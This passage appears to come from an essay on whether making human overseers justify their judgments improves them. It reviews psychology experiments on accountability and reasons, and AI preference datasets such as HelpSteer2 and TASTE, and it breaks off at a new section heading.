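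Whether holding experts to a rule improves their judgments depends on whether their departures from it are random. A nurse who departs from the textbook because a baby's colour looks wrong is using information that the rule leaves out, and holding her to the rule would lose that information. The formulas did well in cases where the experts' departures contained little such information. Shanteau lists clinical psychologists among the professions that perform poorly, so they may have had less tacit expertise to lose.

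Goldberg inferred the clinicians' rules from their judgments rather than asking for their reasons, so his method didn't depend on people accurately reporting how they judge, which they may not do. AI developers do something similar when they train a reward model on overseers' choices. Averaging over many choices removes some of the inconsistency without requiring explanations, but errors that overseers make consistently will remain. Goldberg's result therefore supports learning rules from overseers' judgments more clearly than asking overseers to write down their rules.

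The evidence on whether stating reasons makes people more consistent is mixed. Hoffmann and colleagues cite studies by Robert Ashton from the early 1990s in which stating reasons made people more accurate on tasks where the effects of different features add up, even without social pressure. McMackin and Slovic also found that thinking about reasons helped on an analytic task. But in Hoffmann and colleagues' own Experiment 2, which used this sort of task, having to justify their estimates made people neither more accurate nor more consistent.

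### Code, proofs and research proposals

Code review partly meets Kahneman and Klein's conditions. Programmers soon find out whether a program runs and passes its tests, so they can learn what faulty code tends to look like. But a security hole may go unnoticed for years, and a reviewer who approved it may never hear about it. Experienced programmers could therefore have good intuitions about ordinary bugs and poor ones about security, much as auditors do about accounts and fraud.

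Mathematicians have clearer standards, because a proof is either valid or not and others can check each step. If a step looks suspicious to them, it is worth following up even if they can't yet say what is wrong. Looking for a reason means looking for the error, but a mathematician who has to name it straight away may accept a proof that needed another day's work.

AI output can also make familiar cues less reliable. A human author who uses technical terms fluently has usually studied the subject, so reviewers may have learned to take fluency as a sign of competence. An AI system can write just as fluently when it is wrong. Experts who developed their intuitions on human work may need practice and feedback on AI work before those intuitions deserve the same trust.

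Research proposals are the hardest of the three. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measured how much AI safety researchers agree about them. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored 135 proposals written by an AI model. Four researchers read each proposal, gave it an overall score from 1 to 5, and said how confident they were. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

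Before the discussions, two researchers comparing the same pair of proposals preferred the same one only 53% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. If one proposal in each pair really is better, then one of the researchers is wrong whenever they disagree. They disagreed 47% of the time, so the average researcher can't have been right more than about 76% of the time. If they made their mistakes independently, average accuracy would be about 62%. By comparison, professionals who compared finished work from their own occupation for OpenAI's benchmark agreed 71% of the time.

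Talking through their reasons didn't raise researchers' overall agreement, which was 49% afterward. Agreement reached 68% only for preferences they held with strong confidence after the discussions. Strongly confident preferences had matched 59% of the time beforehand, and with only about 70 comparisons at each stage, the increase could be chance. Averaging the two partners' earlier scores didn't help, so if the increase was real, it came from the conversation itself.

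Baig and colleagues built a test of whether AI models can predict researchers' choices between proposals. They kept only the clearest preferences, 92 pairs in which a strongly confident researcher had scored the two proposals at least two points apart. They estimate that other researchers agree with these choices 77% of the time, while the best AI model matched 60% of them. Because the pairs were selected for being clear-cut, developers shouldn't expect 77% agreement when researchers judge unselected proposals.

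A commenter on the forum post about *TASTE* calculated that the researchers had about ten minutes per proposal for reading and discussion combined, and doubted that this was enough to form a considered opinion. More time might well raise agreement, but it wouldn't supply the feedback that Kahneman and Klein require. Researchers usually wait months to see how a chosen project turns out, and they seldom learn how a rejected one would have turned out.

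The recorded discussions suggest where reasons could help. Baig and colleagues had an AI model sort 129 disagreements by their main cause. In 17%, one researcher had misread the proposal, and in another 9%, one didn't know about relevant earlier work. Someone checking written reasons could catch both kinds of mistake. But 23% came from different expectations about the facts, such as how well a technique would generalise, and 21% from giving different weight to qualities such as importance and novelty. Reasons can show that experts disagree about these things, but not who is right.

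## How having to answer for a judgment changes care and caution

The experiments described so far mostly tested the effect of putting a judgment into words. But overseers who must justify a judgment also know that someone may read their reasons and disagree, which can affect how they judge before they write anything. They may take more care, for example by looking for evidence they would otherwise have missed. They may also become more cautious and choose whatever is easiest to defend.

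Care should make overseers better at telling good work from bad, whereas caution alone only pushes them towards the safer answer. The two are easy to confuse because careful people and cautious people both tend to slow down and feel less sure. In the bug experiments, for instance, Hoffmann and colleagues found that having to justify estimates made people less confident in them but no more accurate.

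### Finding a passage to support a rating

In *Annotator Rationales for Labeling Tasks in Crowdsourcing*, Kutlu, McDonnell and colleagues (2020) found that people's ratings were much more accurate when they had to support them. They paid workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, to rate how relevant 700 web pages were to what someone was searching for. Workers in the standard task only chose one of four ratings, from "Definitely Not Relevant" to "Definitely Relevant", while those in the rationale task also copied two or three sentences from the page to support their rating. Five workers rated each page in each task, for a total of 3,500 ratings per task.

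The researchers compared these ratings with those of trusted assessors from TREC, a research programme run by the US standards agency NIST. Because some pages might have changed since the assessors rated them, one of the researchers rated 200 pages again without seeing the official ratings. The new ratings agreed with the official ones on whether the page was relevant in 95% of cases.

| | Rating only | Rating and excerpt |
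|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of one worker (relevant or not) | 65% | 80% |
| Accuracy of one worker (three levels of relevance) | 47% | 64% |
| Accuracy of five workers' majority (relevant or not) | 84% | 92% |
| Accuracy of five workers' majority (three levels) | 74% | 84% |
| Agreement between workers (Fleiss' kappa) | 0.61 | 0.79 |
| Average time per page, experienced workers | 27 seconds | 29 seconds |

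The researchers measured these gains from the ratings alone, without using the excerpts they had collected. Three ratings with excerpts were more accurate than five without, and both tasks paid five cents a page.

The agreement figures are hard to reconcile with the accuracy figures. Fleiss' kappa is 0 when people agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. A kappa of 0.79 means two workers gave the same verdict on about 90% of pages. But if each worker was right 80% of the time and a simple majority of five was right 92% of the time, two workers can't have agreed on more than about 82% of pages. The figures for the standard task conflict in the same way. Either some of the figures are wrong or the researchers calculated them in ways that aren't comparable, but the accuracy figures matter more.

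The small difference in time applies only to experienced workers, those who rated at least 20 pages. They made up 8% of the workforce but did about half the work. When they had to find an excerpt, even they started out slower and sped up more gradually. In an earlier study by Zaidan and colleagues, two students and one of the researchers marked the words that showed whether a film review was positive, which doubled the time they took.

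When Kutlu and colleagues discarded ratings whose excerpts had little in common with other workers' excerpts for the same page, the accuracy of the majority vote rose from 92% to 96%. But a follow-up study by some of the same researchers found that this filtering reduced accuracy, so the gain may not be reliable. In a third task, new workers saw a first worker's rating and excerpt and said whether they agreed. Accuracy reached 85% with one reviewer and 96% with a majority vote among four, which corrected about four-fifths of the first workers' mistakes.

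### Why the workers became more accurate

Having to find an excerpt may have discouraged cheating. Workers earned the same five cents however well they did, and the researchers set no test questions, so anyone could click at random in the standard task. Finding a believable excerpt for a random answer takes about as much work as doing the job properly. If honest workers were right 80% of the time in both tasks, cheats were right 50% of the time, and half the ratings in the standard task came from cheats, its accuracy would be 65%. The excerpts could then have produced the whole gain by driving the cheats away. Half would be a large share, especially as experienced workers spent an average of 27 seconds on each page, but a smaller share could still explain part of the gain.

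Another possibility is that different people did the two tasks. Workers on Mechanical Turk choose their own jobs, and Kutlu and colleagues don't describe assigning workers to tasks at random. Because both tasks paid the same, less conscientious workers may have avoided or abandoned the one that looked like more effort. A few people could have made a large difference, since roughly 33 of the about 415 workers on each task did half its ratings.

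The researchers checked whether experience could explain the gain, using the 43% of the data they still had. Experienced workers did a similar share of the ratings in both tasks. Their accuracy was 63% without excerpts and 78.5% with them, compared with 61.5% and 74.7% for less experienced workers. Experience therefore doesn't explain the difference, but experienced workers aren't necessarily more careful than new ones.

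Pay doesn't fully explain it either. *Why Is That Relevant?* (McDonnell, Lease and colleagues, 2016), which first reported this research, describes a pilot with 70 pages in which the rationale task paid ten cents and the standard task five. The pilot showed essentially the same pattern as the main study. However, higher pay may also attract different workers, and the official ratings used as the pilot's answer key disagreed with both the workers and one of the researchers, who never found out why.

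Finally, the excerpt may have helped because finding one is a large part of judging relevance. One worker was given an animal sanctuary's page to judge for someone who wanted to adopt a dog. The worker copied a line almost entirely about pigs and rated the page "Probably Not Relevant". A worker who only had to click might have seen the word "adoption" and stopped reading.

If this is the explanation, excerpts should help most when a short passage can settle the matter. A passage can show that a page is relevant but not that it's irrelevant, because the useful part might be somewhere else. Workers who rated pages as irrelevant sometimes copied an error message or placeholder Latin text, or just wrote "N/A". Kutlu and colleagues don't report accuracy separately for relevant and irrelevant pages, so we can't tell whether the gain was larger for relevant ones, or how much of it came from a change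 in response bias.

Free-text reasons have not always had the same benefit. Kutlu and colleagues cite a 2017 study by Chang and colleagues in which asking workers to justify their image labels in writing did not improve accuracy by itself. That could be because writing a justification doesn't make people search the image, or because vague text is hard to check and so does little to deter cheating. In a 2016 study by Drapeau and colleagues, workers justified their answers and then reconsidered them after seeing an argument for the opposite answer. Accuracy generally improved, but spending the same money on more answers without justifications improved it more.

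If asking for excerpts mainly deters cheating, it will do little for well-paid professionals whom a developer already supervises. But if it mainly makes people search, it could help even conscientious experts find a false claim or a contradiction. The developer could test this by randomly assigning overseers to copy a supporting passage, the third sentence of the answer, or nothing. Copying the third sentence is easy to check but involves no search for evidence. If it improved accuracy as much as copying a supporting passage did, the search would not explain the improvement.

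The difference between proving relevance and proving irrelevance also has a counterpart in AI oversight. An overseer who rejects an answer can quote the flaw, but one who approves it can't quote a passage that shows it has no flaws. Asking for excerpts only with rejections would avoid this problem, but it would also make approval less work, and overseers in a hurry might approve answers they have doubts about. Kutlu and colleagues kept asking for excerpts from irrelevant pages partly because workers might otherwise have chosen "not relevant" to save effort.

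### When an audience improves judgment

Psychologists use "accountability" to mean the expectation of having to justify oneself to others. Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, reviewed a large body of research on when it reduces bias, makes no difference or makes bias worse. Philip Tetlock, who did many of the experiments, explained when accountability improves judgment in an interview with Government Executive (2017). Before they decide, people must expect to answer to an audience that they respect but whose views they don't know. They must also not feel under pressure to defend something they have already said or done. Tetlock added that most forms of accountability don't improve judgment.

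These conditions make sense because they rule out easier options. People who know what their audience thinks can agree with it, and people who have already committed themselves can defend what they said. If neither option is open, the best way to prepare is to think of possible objections and check whether the judgment holds up against them. Tetlock and Boettger (1989), in *Accountability*, call this "preemptive self-criticism" and report that it has improved judgment in several experiments. In one experiment about a legal case, people who expected to justify their views remembered more of the evidence and no longer gave too much weight to what they had read first.

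Tetlock and Kim (1987), in *Accountability and Judgment Processes in a Personality Prediction Task*, tested whether it matters when people learn that they will have to justify a judgment. Participants saw how someone had answered 16 questions on a personality test and predicted that person's answers to 16 more. One group was anonymous. A second learned that they would have to justify their predictions before they read the person's answers, and a third learned this only afterwards. People who knew before reading predicted more accurately than either of the other groups, and their confidence was better calibrated. The third group also expected to justify their predictions, so that expectation alone wasn't enough to produce the benefit, which seems to have come from reading the evidence differently.

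Later research didn't find the same gain in accuracy. In Ruscio's *The Role of Complex Thought in Clinical Prediction* (2000), 112 students predicted how antisocial each of 100 men was on a scale from 0 to 19. They based each prediction on two to eight of the man's scores on a personality questionnaire. Half the students believed that not even the experimenter could identify their answers. The other half signed a form agreeing to a recorded discussion in which they would have to justify their method in front of other students. For each prediction, all the students also gave a range that they thought had a 75% chance of containing the right answer.

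Students were overconfident throughout, and expecting the discussion made their ranges more realistic in only some versions of the task. Expecting the discussion was unrelated to accuracy, possibly because Ruscio had already told the students which scores were good predictors and which were poor ones. People who know what to look at may gain less from studying the evidence more closely. The same could be true of overseers with detailed guidelines.

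Research also suggests that people judge better when they expect to be asked how they reached a judgment than when they expect to be asked whether it was right. *Process Versus Outcome Accountability* (Patil, Vieider and Tetlock, 2014) reviews experiments that compared the two. People who expected to explain their process were less likely to keep investing in a failing course of action because of what they had already spent. They also gave better-calibrated probabilities in experiments by Siegel-Jacobs and Yates (1996), who proposed that being judged on results makes people anxious but gives them no guidance on how to do better, whereas people who expect questions about their method can feel safe as long as they use a sound one.

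But Patil and colleagues point out that many of these experiments changed two things at once. People in the process groups usually expected an interview about how they had reached their decisions, which may have made them feel that the researchers valued their opinions. People in the outcome groups often expected only a score or a bonus. Some of the benefit may therefore have come from feeling respected, and a developer might not get that benefit from a form that demands a reason for every rating.

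### Giving weight to irrelevant details

Taking more care doesn't help if people focus on the wrong information. Tetlock and Boettger asked 160 students to predict a student's grade average and, separately, how likely a therapy patient was to be a child abuser. Half the participants thought their answers were anonymous, and the other half expected a recorded interview about how they used the information.

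For the grade prediction, participants in the simplest version knew only that a student called Robert studied either 3 or 31 hours a week. Others also learned irrelevant facts, such as that he played tennis a few times a month or had never dated anyone for longer than two months. A third version added facts that supported the same prediction as his study hours. For example, the Robert who studied 31 hours also enjoyed intellectual activities. A fourth added facts that supported the opposite prediction. The researchers told participants that the average grade was about 3.0 and that they should predict this if they had no useful information. The patient's description had the same four versions, and participants rated the likelihood of abuse from 1 to 11, where 6 meant average.

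The table shows how far predictions were from average in the direction that the relevant facts suggested.

| Facts given | Grades: anonymous | Grades: accountable | Abuse: anonymous | Abuse: accountable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant only | 0.58 | 0.62 | 2.35 | 2.55 |
| With irrelevant facts | 0.32 | 0.11 | 1.45 | 0.45 |
| With supporting facts | 0.67 | 0.78 | 2.65 | 3.65 |
| With contradictory facts | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.25 |

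Irrelevant facts made everyone's predictions less extreme, but the effect was much larger for accountable participants, who expected an interview. For predictions of grades, the irrelevant facts reduced the distance from average by 45% among anonymous participants and 82% among accountable ones. For predictions of abuse, the reductions were 38% and 82%. Accountable participants who read the irrelevant facts predicted a gap of about 0.2 grade points between a student who studied 31 hours a week and one who studied 3, compared with about 0.6 for anonymous participants.

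Accountability made predictions slightly more extreme when participants had only relevant facts, and more extreme again when they had supporting facts, so the accountable participants weren't just retreating to the middle of the scale. What they wrote about Robert also shows how hard they tried to use every detail. One person took his short relationships as a sign of emotional instability, which would hurt his grades. Another decided that someone who plays sport must have a lot of energy, which would improve his grades.

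Participants may have had some excuse for using the irrelevant facts. Someone who expects to discuss the evidence with researchers could reasonably assume that they had included each fact for a reason, even though the instructions warned that the information might not be useful. The researchers classed a fact as irrelevant if at least 80% of a separate group of students said it had no value, which doesn't prove that it had none. Each average in the table comes from only 20 people, but the effect appeared in both prediction tasks.

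This result matters for overseers because AI systems can produce a lot of accurate text that has no bearing on whether the answer is right. An overseer who expects to be asked about a long report may feel obliged to take account of its background section, tidy table and polite tone, which would probably be easy to mention in a rationale. The overall rating could then depend less on whether the conclusion follows from the evidence. In that case, taking more care would make the overseer worse at telling right answers from wrong ones (lower discrimination, in signal-detection terms).

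### Choosing what is easiest to defend

Tetlock and Boettger's participants had evidence that favoured one prediction over another. When people can't tell which option is best, having to justify their choice could influence it more. Simonson (1989), in *Choice Based on Reasons*, tested this by having students choose between imaginary products. Some students were promised confidentiality. Others had to put their names on the questionnaire and were told that a booklet of everyone's choices would go to their class, which would evaluate them and might ask for reasons.

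Some of the choices included a decoy. In one choice, the two main options were a six-pack of beer for $1.90 with a quality score of 65 and one for $2.80 with a score of 75. Neither was clearly better. In one version, Simonson added a third beer that also scored 75 but cost $3.10. Hardly anyone should want it, since the $2.80 beer is just as good and cheaper, but it gives people a reason to choose the $2.80 beer that doesn't depend on how much they care about quality. In another version, the decoy was a $2.20 beer that scored 65, which made the $1.90 beer look like the sensible choice.

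The main experiment had 372 students at three universities. Among those promised confidentiality, 57% chose the $2.80 beer when the decoy favoured the cheaper beer, and 67% when it favoured the $2.80 beer. Among students who expected to answer to their class, the figures were 53% and 87%. Across two beers and two cars, changing the decoy shifted choices about 17 percentage points more among these students than among those promised confidentiality, a statistically significant difference.

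These results don't show how many choices were wrong, because nobody can say which beer a student should have preferred. But a decoy that is worse than one of the other options shouldn't change which of those options is better. If it changes someone's choice, at least one of their choices, with or without the decoy, is not the best by their own standards. Patil and colleagues cite a 2006 study by Slaughter, Bagger and Li in which people who had to justify their procedures were also susceptible to decoys.

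Simonson also predicted that having to justify a choice would make people prefer compromises, but the evidence for this is much weaker. On average, students chose a product 17.5 percentage points more often when it fell between two others than when it was at one end. In a pilot with 147 students, this preference was significantly stronger among those who expected an evaluation, but in the main experiment it was only 2.6 points stronger, which was not significant.

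Simonson found a significant difference by looking only at students from his own university, who seem to have taken the prospect of an evaluation more seriously than students elsewhere. The warning may have been too weak at the other two universities, but it was strong enough to increase the effect of the decoys across the whole sample. Looking at one university after finding no significant overall difference also makes a chance finding more likely.

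A further study suggests why decoys and compromises might work differently. Simonson asked 100 other students how the class would react to each choice. They expected an option that clearly beat a decoy to be easier to justify and less likely to attract criticism. They expected a middle option to attract less criticism but be no easier to justify, perhaps because a compromise isn't the best at anything. Someone who only wants to avoid criticism may therefore choose the middle option, while someone who has to produce an argument may look for an option with a clear advantage.

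Caution can also be mistaken for care. In Simonson's last study, 21 graduate students thought aloud while choosing. Of the recordings that ended in the compromise option, 71% were longer than the median, compared with 32% of the others. Students who chose the compromise were also more likely to discuss both the advantages and the disadvantages of their choice. An auditor might read such a record as evidence of a good decision, when the person may only have had trouble deciding.

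For overseers, the risk is probably greatest when two answers are close in quality. Overseers who compare only two answers see no decoy, and they have no middle option unless the form allows a tie. But those who rank several answers could favour one because a slightly worse version of it is also on the list. Caution could also make their ratings milder, though Tetlock and Boettger's results suggest this is less likely when the evidence clearly points one way.

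### When overseers know what the audience wants

Most overseers know something about the views of the people who will read their reasons. Developers write guidelines that describe a good answer, and lead annotators send back work that doesn't follow them. Patil and colleagues argue that laboratory research on accountability is least reliable in this situation. Most of the experiments deliberately left participants unsure what their evaluators would count as a good method, which encouraged participants to think through every side. Organisations usually tell people what a good method is, so people can follow it without thinking, even when it is a bad one.

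*Do the Right Thing* tested accountability in a simulated meeting about an advertisement. The participants were account managers, researchers and creative staff from several advertising agencies, with real workplace loyalties. Accountability could lead them to emphasise whatever was acceptable to the people they felt they answered to, instead of the most accurate information. A review by Hall (2015) lists other harms that studies have linked to accountability, including more age stereotyping and flawed performance evaluations.

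Conforming to guidelines is sometimes useful. If a developer wants every overseer to reject answers that give dangerous instructions, it helps if overseers know this and expect someone to check. Conformity becomes a problem when the guidelines miss something. An overseer who notices a fault that the guidelines don't mention has to choose between reporting it, which may require a long defence, and giving the rating the auditor expects. If most overseers chose the expected rating, the auditor would find nothing wrong with their ratings.

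The project in which annotators compared AI research reports met one of Tetlock's conditions but probably not another. After the first pair, annotators knew they would be asked for reasons, but the reader was a lead annotator on the same project, whose views they could probably guess. The project audited every item marked low-confidence but few others, so an annotator who wanted to avoid questions could claim to be sure. This would hide the difficult items that the auditor most needed to see and make the confidence ratings less useful for deciding whom to believe. The developers could check for this by auditing a larger random sample and measuring how often high-confidence choices were wrong.

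## Written reasons in the data that train AI models

An overseer's rationale can affect an AI model even if writing it didn't change the overseer's judgment. Some developers use rationales to decide which judgments to keep, or train models to write similar rationales. Others discard the rationales, so asking for them can affect the model only by changing the overseers' judgments.

### Two datasets with written reasons

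In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) describe what they believe was the first public, general-purpose set of preference judgments about AI responses with human-written reasons. Nvidia followed it with HelpSteer3-Preference, the larger dataset described earlier.

The data company Scale AI gave each HelpSteer2 task to three to five annotators. They read a user's request and two AI answers, rated each answer for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, then chose the better one and justified the choice. They couldn't call a tie, but they could reject both answers as invalid. More than 6,400 annotators from 77 countries and regions worked on HelpSteer3. Wang and colleagues required annotators to have a relevant degree to judge science and mathematics answers, work experience to judge code, and fluency to judge answers in other languages.

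HelpSteer2's annotators gave ten ratings before they explained a choice, so they had a ready-made vocabulary for their reasons. The HelpSteer3 guidelines also told annotators to make their preference consistent with their helpfulness scores. Anyone whose overall impression didn't match their scores had to change one or the other, so scoring could affect the choice before they explained it.

HelpSteer2 gave annotators little guidance on how to write a justification, and the average one was 483 characters, or about four sentences. For HelpSteer3, Wang and colleagues set a limit of one to two sentences, and the average fell to 215 characters. Annotators also mentioned fewer considerations. Words about correctness appeared in 67.7% of HelpSteer2 justifications and 49.4% of HelpSteer3 ones, and words about length or detail fell from 46.5% to 31.2%. The tasks and the annotators' qualifications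 had also changed, but people limited to two sentences will leave things out.

This is a problem for methods that learn from what people don't mention. In an example from *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, someone prefers a mushroom because of its colour and shape, which might imply that they don't care about its weight. The inference is reasonable if people know everything that influenced them and have room to list it. If they can write only two sentences, they might leave out the third most important feature, which could then look irrelevant.

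### Which reasons reach the model

Developers usually clean the data before training on it. The HelpSteer2 team removed outlying judgments, as in HelpSteer3, along with tasks on which the remaining judgments still differed widely or averaged to no preference. This raised the agreement score from 0.489 to 0.878. The team also discarded the 7.6% of justifications that never stated which answer was better. In some of these, annotators had written that the two answers were equally good, a choice the form hadn't offered. Discarding them removed evidence that some of the choices were close to arbitrary.

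The team also made a smaller set with one justification per task, picked at random from those written by annotators who agreed with the overall verdict. Anyone who reads only this set will see no reasons for the losing side and may think the choices were more clear-cut than they were.

Rejecting judgments because of their rationales can shift the labels even if no overseer changes their mind. Suppose 100 overseers prefer one report for its deeper argument and 100 prefer another for its presentation. An auditor rejects 20% of the first group's rationales as vague but only 5% of the second group's, because presentation is easier to describe. That leaves 80 votes for the deeper report, whose share falls from 50% to 46%, and 95 for the better-presented one. Filtering by rationale can also help. Kutlu and colleagues improved accuracy by discarding ratings with unusual excerpts, but a follow-up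 study found the opposite.

The HelpSteer2 team then tested whether a model learns more from the reasons than from the choices alone. Annotators had stated their verdict in the first sentence of 85% of the justifications. The team moved it to the end so that the model would learn to give reasons before choosing. The model therefore learned to reach a verdict from text that annotators had mostly written to defend a choice they had already made. If a stated reason wasn't what had decided the annotator's choice, the model still learned to base its verdict on it.

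On RewardBench, which tests whether models can pick the better of two answers, the model trained on full justifications scored 88.1%, while one trained in the same way on the choices alone scored 90.0%. The team's best reward model, which gives each answer a number instead of writing about it, scored 94.1%. Wang and colleagues suggest that a model can infer people's reasons for preferring an answer better than people can explain them. Justifications helped slightly on hard comparisons of ordinary chat answers (82.2% against 80.0%), which most resembled the training data. The overall loss came mainly from mathematics and code, where the score was 84.9% with justifications and 90.9% without. These results come from one small dataset of free-form reasons, and more structured reasons might work better.

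Nvidia trained two kinds of reward model on HelpSteer3, and neither learned from the annotators' written reasons. One learned from the annotators' choices. The other learned to write its own analysis, but Nvidia rewarded it only for matching the annotators' scores and preferences.

A model that does learn from people's reasons may also pick up their habits. In *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal*, Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026) studied four annotators who explained their judgments about the same pairs of sentences. After removing as much of the subject matter's influence as they could, the researchers trained a program to identify who had written the explanations. It was right 57% of the time from one explanation and 96% of the time from the average of 50, compared with 25% for guessing. These stable habits might reflect how the annotators judged or only how they wrote. An auditor can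 learn little about an overseer from a single rationale, but a few dozen could show that the overseer always gives the same kind of reason.

### What people say about substance and style

The HelpSteer2 team also had an AI model check each justification for 24 considerations. It found that 90.1% of the justifications mentioned something the team linked to the substance of the answer, 5.9% mentioned style, and 1.4% mentioned agreeing with the user or matching the user's writing style. The team took this as a sign that its guidance had kept annotators focused on substance.

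The figures depend heavily on how the team grouped the considerations. The team counted being well written (38.0% of justifications), concise (19.7%) or well structured (13.5%) as substance, though many people would call these style. The style group covered only qualities such as being friendly, funny or persuasive.

More importantly, the figures show what annotators wrote, which may not be what influenced them. The guidelines ranked following instructions and correctness above formatting and clarity, and didn't list friendliness. Annotators who knew a friendly tone had influenced them therefore had good reason to mention something else. The research on introspection suggests that others might not have known the tone had influenced them.

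A written justification is also unlikely to show whether the order of the answers influenced the annotator. HelpSteer2's annotators preferred the second answer in 41.6% of tasks and the first in 36.5%. Wang and colleagues point out that stronger models may have written more of the second answers. But if people liked an answer more because they read it last, they would probably have credited its clarity or detail, just as the shoppers in Nisbett and Wilson's experiment never mentioned the stockings' position.

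### Comparing reasons with what predicts choices

To find out what influenced people, researchers need to look at their choices as well as their reasons. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, developed a way to do this without deciding beforehand which features to look for. They represented each answer as a list of numbers and subtracted one answer's list from the other's. They then trained a sparse autoencoder, a model that breaks such differences down into a few recurring features. It learned 32 features for each dataset, of which about four applied to a typical pair. Another AI model described each feature in words, such as "uses emojis". Finally, the researchers estimated how well each feature predicted people's choices:

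P(A preferred) = σ(α + β × feature + γ × difference in length)

Here σ turns any number into a probability. If β is positive, people tend to choose the answer with more of the feature, after allowing for length.

One of the seven datasets, Community Alignment, includes some annotators' explanations of their choices. For 5,000 pairs, an AI model checked whether the explanation matched any of the features that distinguished the two answers. The explanation matched at least one in 60.4% of cases, compared with 33.3% for features that didn't distinguish the answers. Movva and colleagues found the 60.4% rate surprisingly high, given how badly people often describe their own reasoning.

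But the match shows only that people tended to name real differences between the answers. Someone could choose an answer for its layout but praise its practical advice, and the explanation would still match if the advice also differed. The 33.3% also suggests that many explanations were vague enough, or the AI model's criteria loose enough, for a match to happen by chance. So the 60.4% figure isn't the share of people who correctly identified what influenced them.

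Formatting strongly predicted which answers people chose. In Community Alignment, an answer in paragraphs instead of bullet points was 48 percentage points less likely to win. On LMArena, a website where people vote between AI answers, headings, lists and bold text added 19 points. These results show that formatting can matter far more than one would expect from the 5.9% figure, but they come from different datasets than HelpSteer2, so they don't show that its annotators hid a liking for neat layout.

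Features that predict choices don't necessarily cause them either. Community Alignment's annotators strongly disfavoured answers that stressed sustainability, although 75% of them described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning. Movva and colleagues found that the topic was usually irrelevant to what the user had asked. To find out whether a feature influences choices, a developer would have to vary it directly, for instance by showing the same answer to some overseers in paragraphs and to others in bullet points.

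Predictive features can also help developers correct labels without relying on anyone's reasons. LMArena users tended to vote against answers that refused harmful requests. When Movva and colleagues reversed the labels on the 1,000 clearest cases, a reward model's accuracy on safety questions rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, compared with 25% for random guessing. *Inverse Constitutional AI* describes a related method, in which an AI model infers written principles that would reproduce people's choices. Neither method identifies which preferences to correct, so Movva and colleagues had to decide for themselves that the refusals were right.

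### Watching how people read

In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) had 300 people judge 1,000 pairs of AI answers, with three people on each pair. The researchers blurred all the text except where the person held the mouse, so they could record which words each person read, in what order and for how long. After each choice, participants picked a reason from a short list, such as "More Helpful" or "More Concise".

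Participants often decided without reading everything. They skipped more words towards the end of an answer, and on average they skipped about 22 words of the answer they rejected and 16 of the one they chose. In 54% of trials they went back to text they had already read, most often in the answer they ended up choosing. De Langis and colleagues think this was a final check. Participants may also have been looking for a reason, since they knew after the first pair that they would have to give one.

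People who agreed with each other were more likely to have reread something. People who disagreed were more likely to have gone back and forth between the answers, and they read slightly more slowly. The link between picking the same reason and agreeing was less clear (p = .055). However, harder pairs of answers could cause both the back-and-forth and the disagreement.

A reading record can sometimes disprove a stated reason, such as when an overseer writes that an answer reaches a better conclusion but never uncovered its last paragraph. But the record can't show how much a sentence influenced the judgment or whether the reader liked it. In one example, a participant spent a long time on a claim that people use mayonnaise as a weapon, then chose the answer that contained it. Recording may also change how people read. In a survey of 68 pilot participants, seven complained that the mouse tracking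 slowed them down.

### When there is no preference to explain

Sometimes an overseer has no real preference. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that developers too often treat every label as a genuine preference. They draw on decades of survey research in which people gave opinions on issues they had never thought about, then gave different ones when asked again months later. Other preferences are real at the time but depend on the wording of the question. In two datasets of judgments about AI, Ghafouri and colleagues removed the annotators who had answered most inconsistently. The majority verdict on whether something was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts, and average ratings moved by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. Some close majorities would flip no matter which annotators were removed, so inconsistency may not explain all of the 18.6%.

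Requiring a reason could hide the fact that an overseer has no preference, because they can still cite a difference between two answers, and their rationale will look like everyone else's. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest testing whether people give the same judgment when an item is repeated, or when the wording or order changes. These tests don't depend on what people say about their choices.

Reasons are more useful for finding out what people think they are judging. One annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative, while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. Each could judge consistently, so showing them the same items again wouldn't reveal the difference, but their written reasons might.

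### How a small shift can flip a label

The reasons people give may not accurately describe their choice. The experiments on reasons analysis suggest that asking for reasons can also change the choice, because people give more weight to what is easy to put into words. An invented example shows how this could affect training.

Suppose report X scores 0.9 for depth and 0.4 for polish, while report Y scores 0.6 for depth and 0.9 for polish. When nobody asks for reasons, an overseer gives depth a weight of 0.7 and polish a weight of 0.3:

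X = 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.75

Y = 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.69

The overseer picks X. Polish is easier to describe, so when the overseer has to give reasons, both weights become 0.5:

X = 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.65

Y = 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.75

Now the overseer picks Y and can truthfully write that Y is better presented. If w is the weight on depth, X leads by 0.8w − 0.5, so the overseer picks X whenever w is above 0.625. Lowering w from 0.7 to 0.65 would leave this label unchanged but could flip the label on a pair with closer scores.

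Developers often ask several people to judge the same pair, which helps if their errors differ. Suppose the weight overseers put on depth varies around the average with a standard deviation of 0.15. The table shows how often a majority would then pick X.

| Number of overseers | Average weight on depth 0.7 (no reasons) | Average weight on depth 0.5 (with reasons) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69% | 20% |
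| 5 | 83% | 6% |
| 25 | 98% | Under 0.1% |

Adding overseers makes the result more consistent in both cases, but when giving reasons has shifted everyone the same way, it makes the wrong answer more likely. The shift would also raise the share of pairs of overseers who agree from 57% to 68%, because more overseers would be on the same side.

Training can then turn a moderate shift in the overseers' weights into a complete change in what the system improves. Suppose the reward model learns the overseers' average weights, and a given amount of training can raise either the depth of the system's reports by 0.1 or their polish by 0.2. With weights of 0.7 on depth and 0.3 on polish, improving depth raises the reward by 0.07 and improving polish raises it by 0.06, so the system learns to write deeper reports. With equal weights, the gains are 0.05 for depth and 0.10 for polish, so it learns to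 write more polished ones.

### A case of amplification

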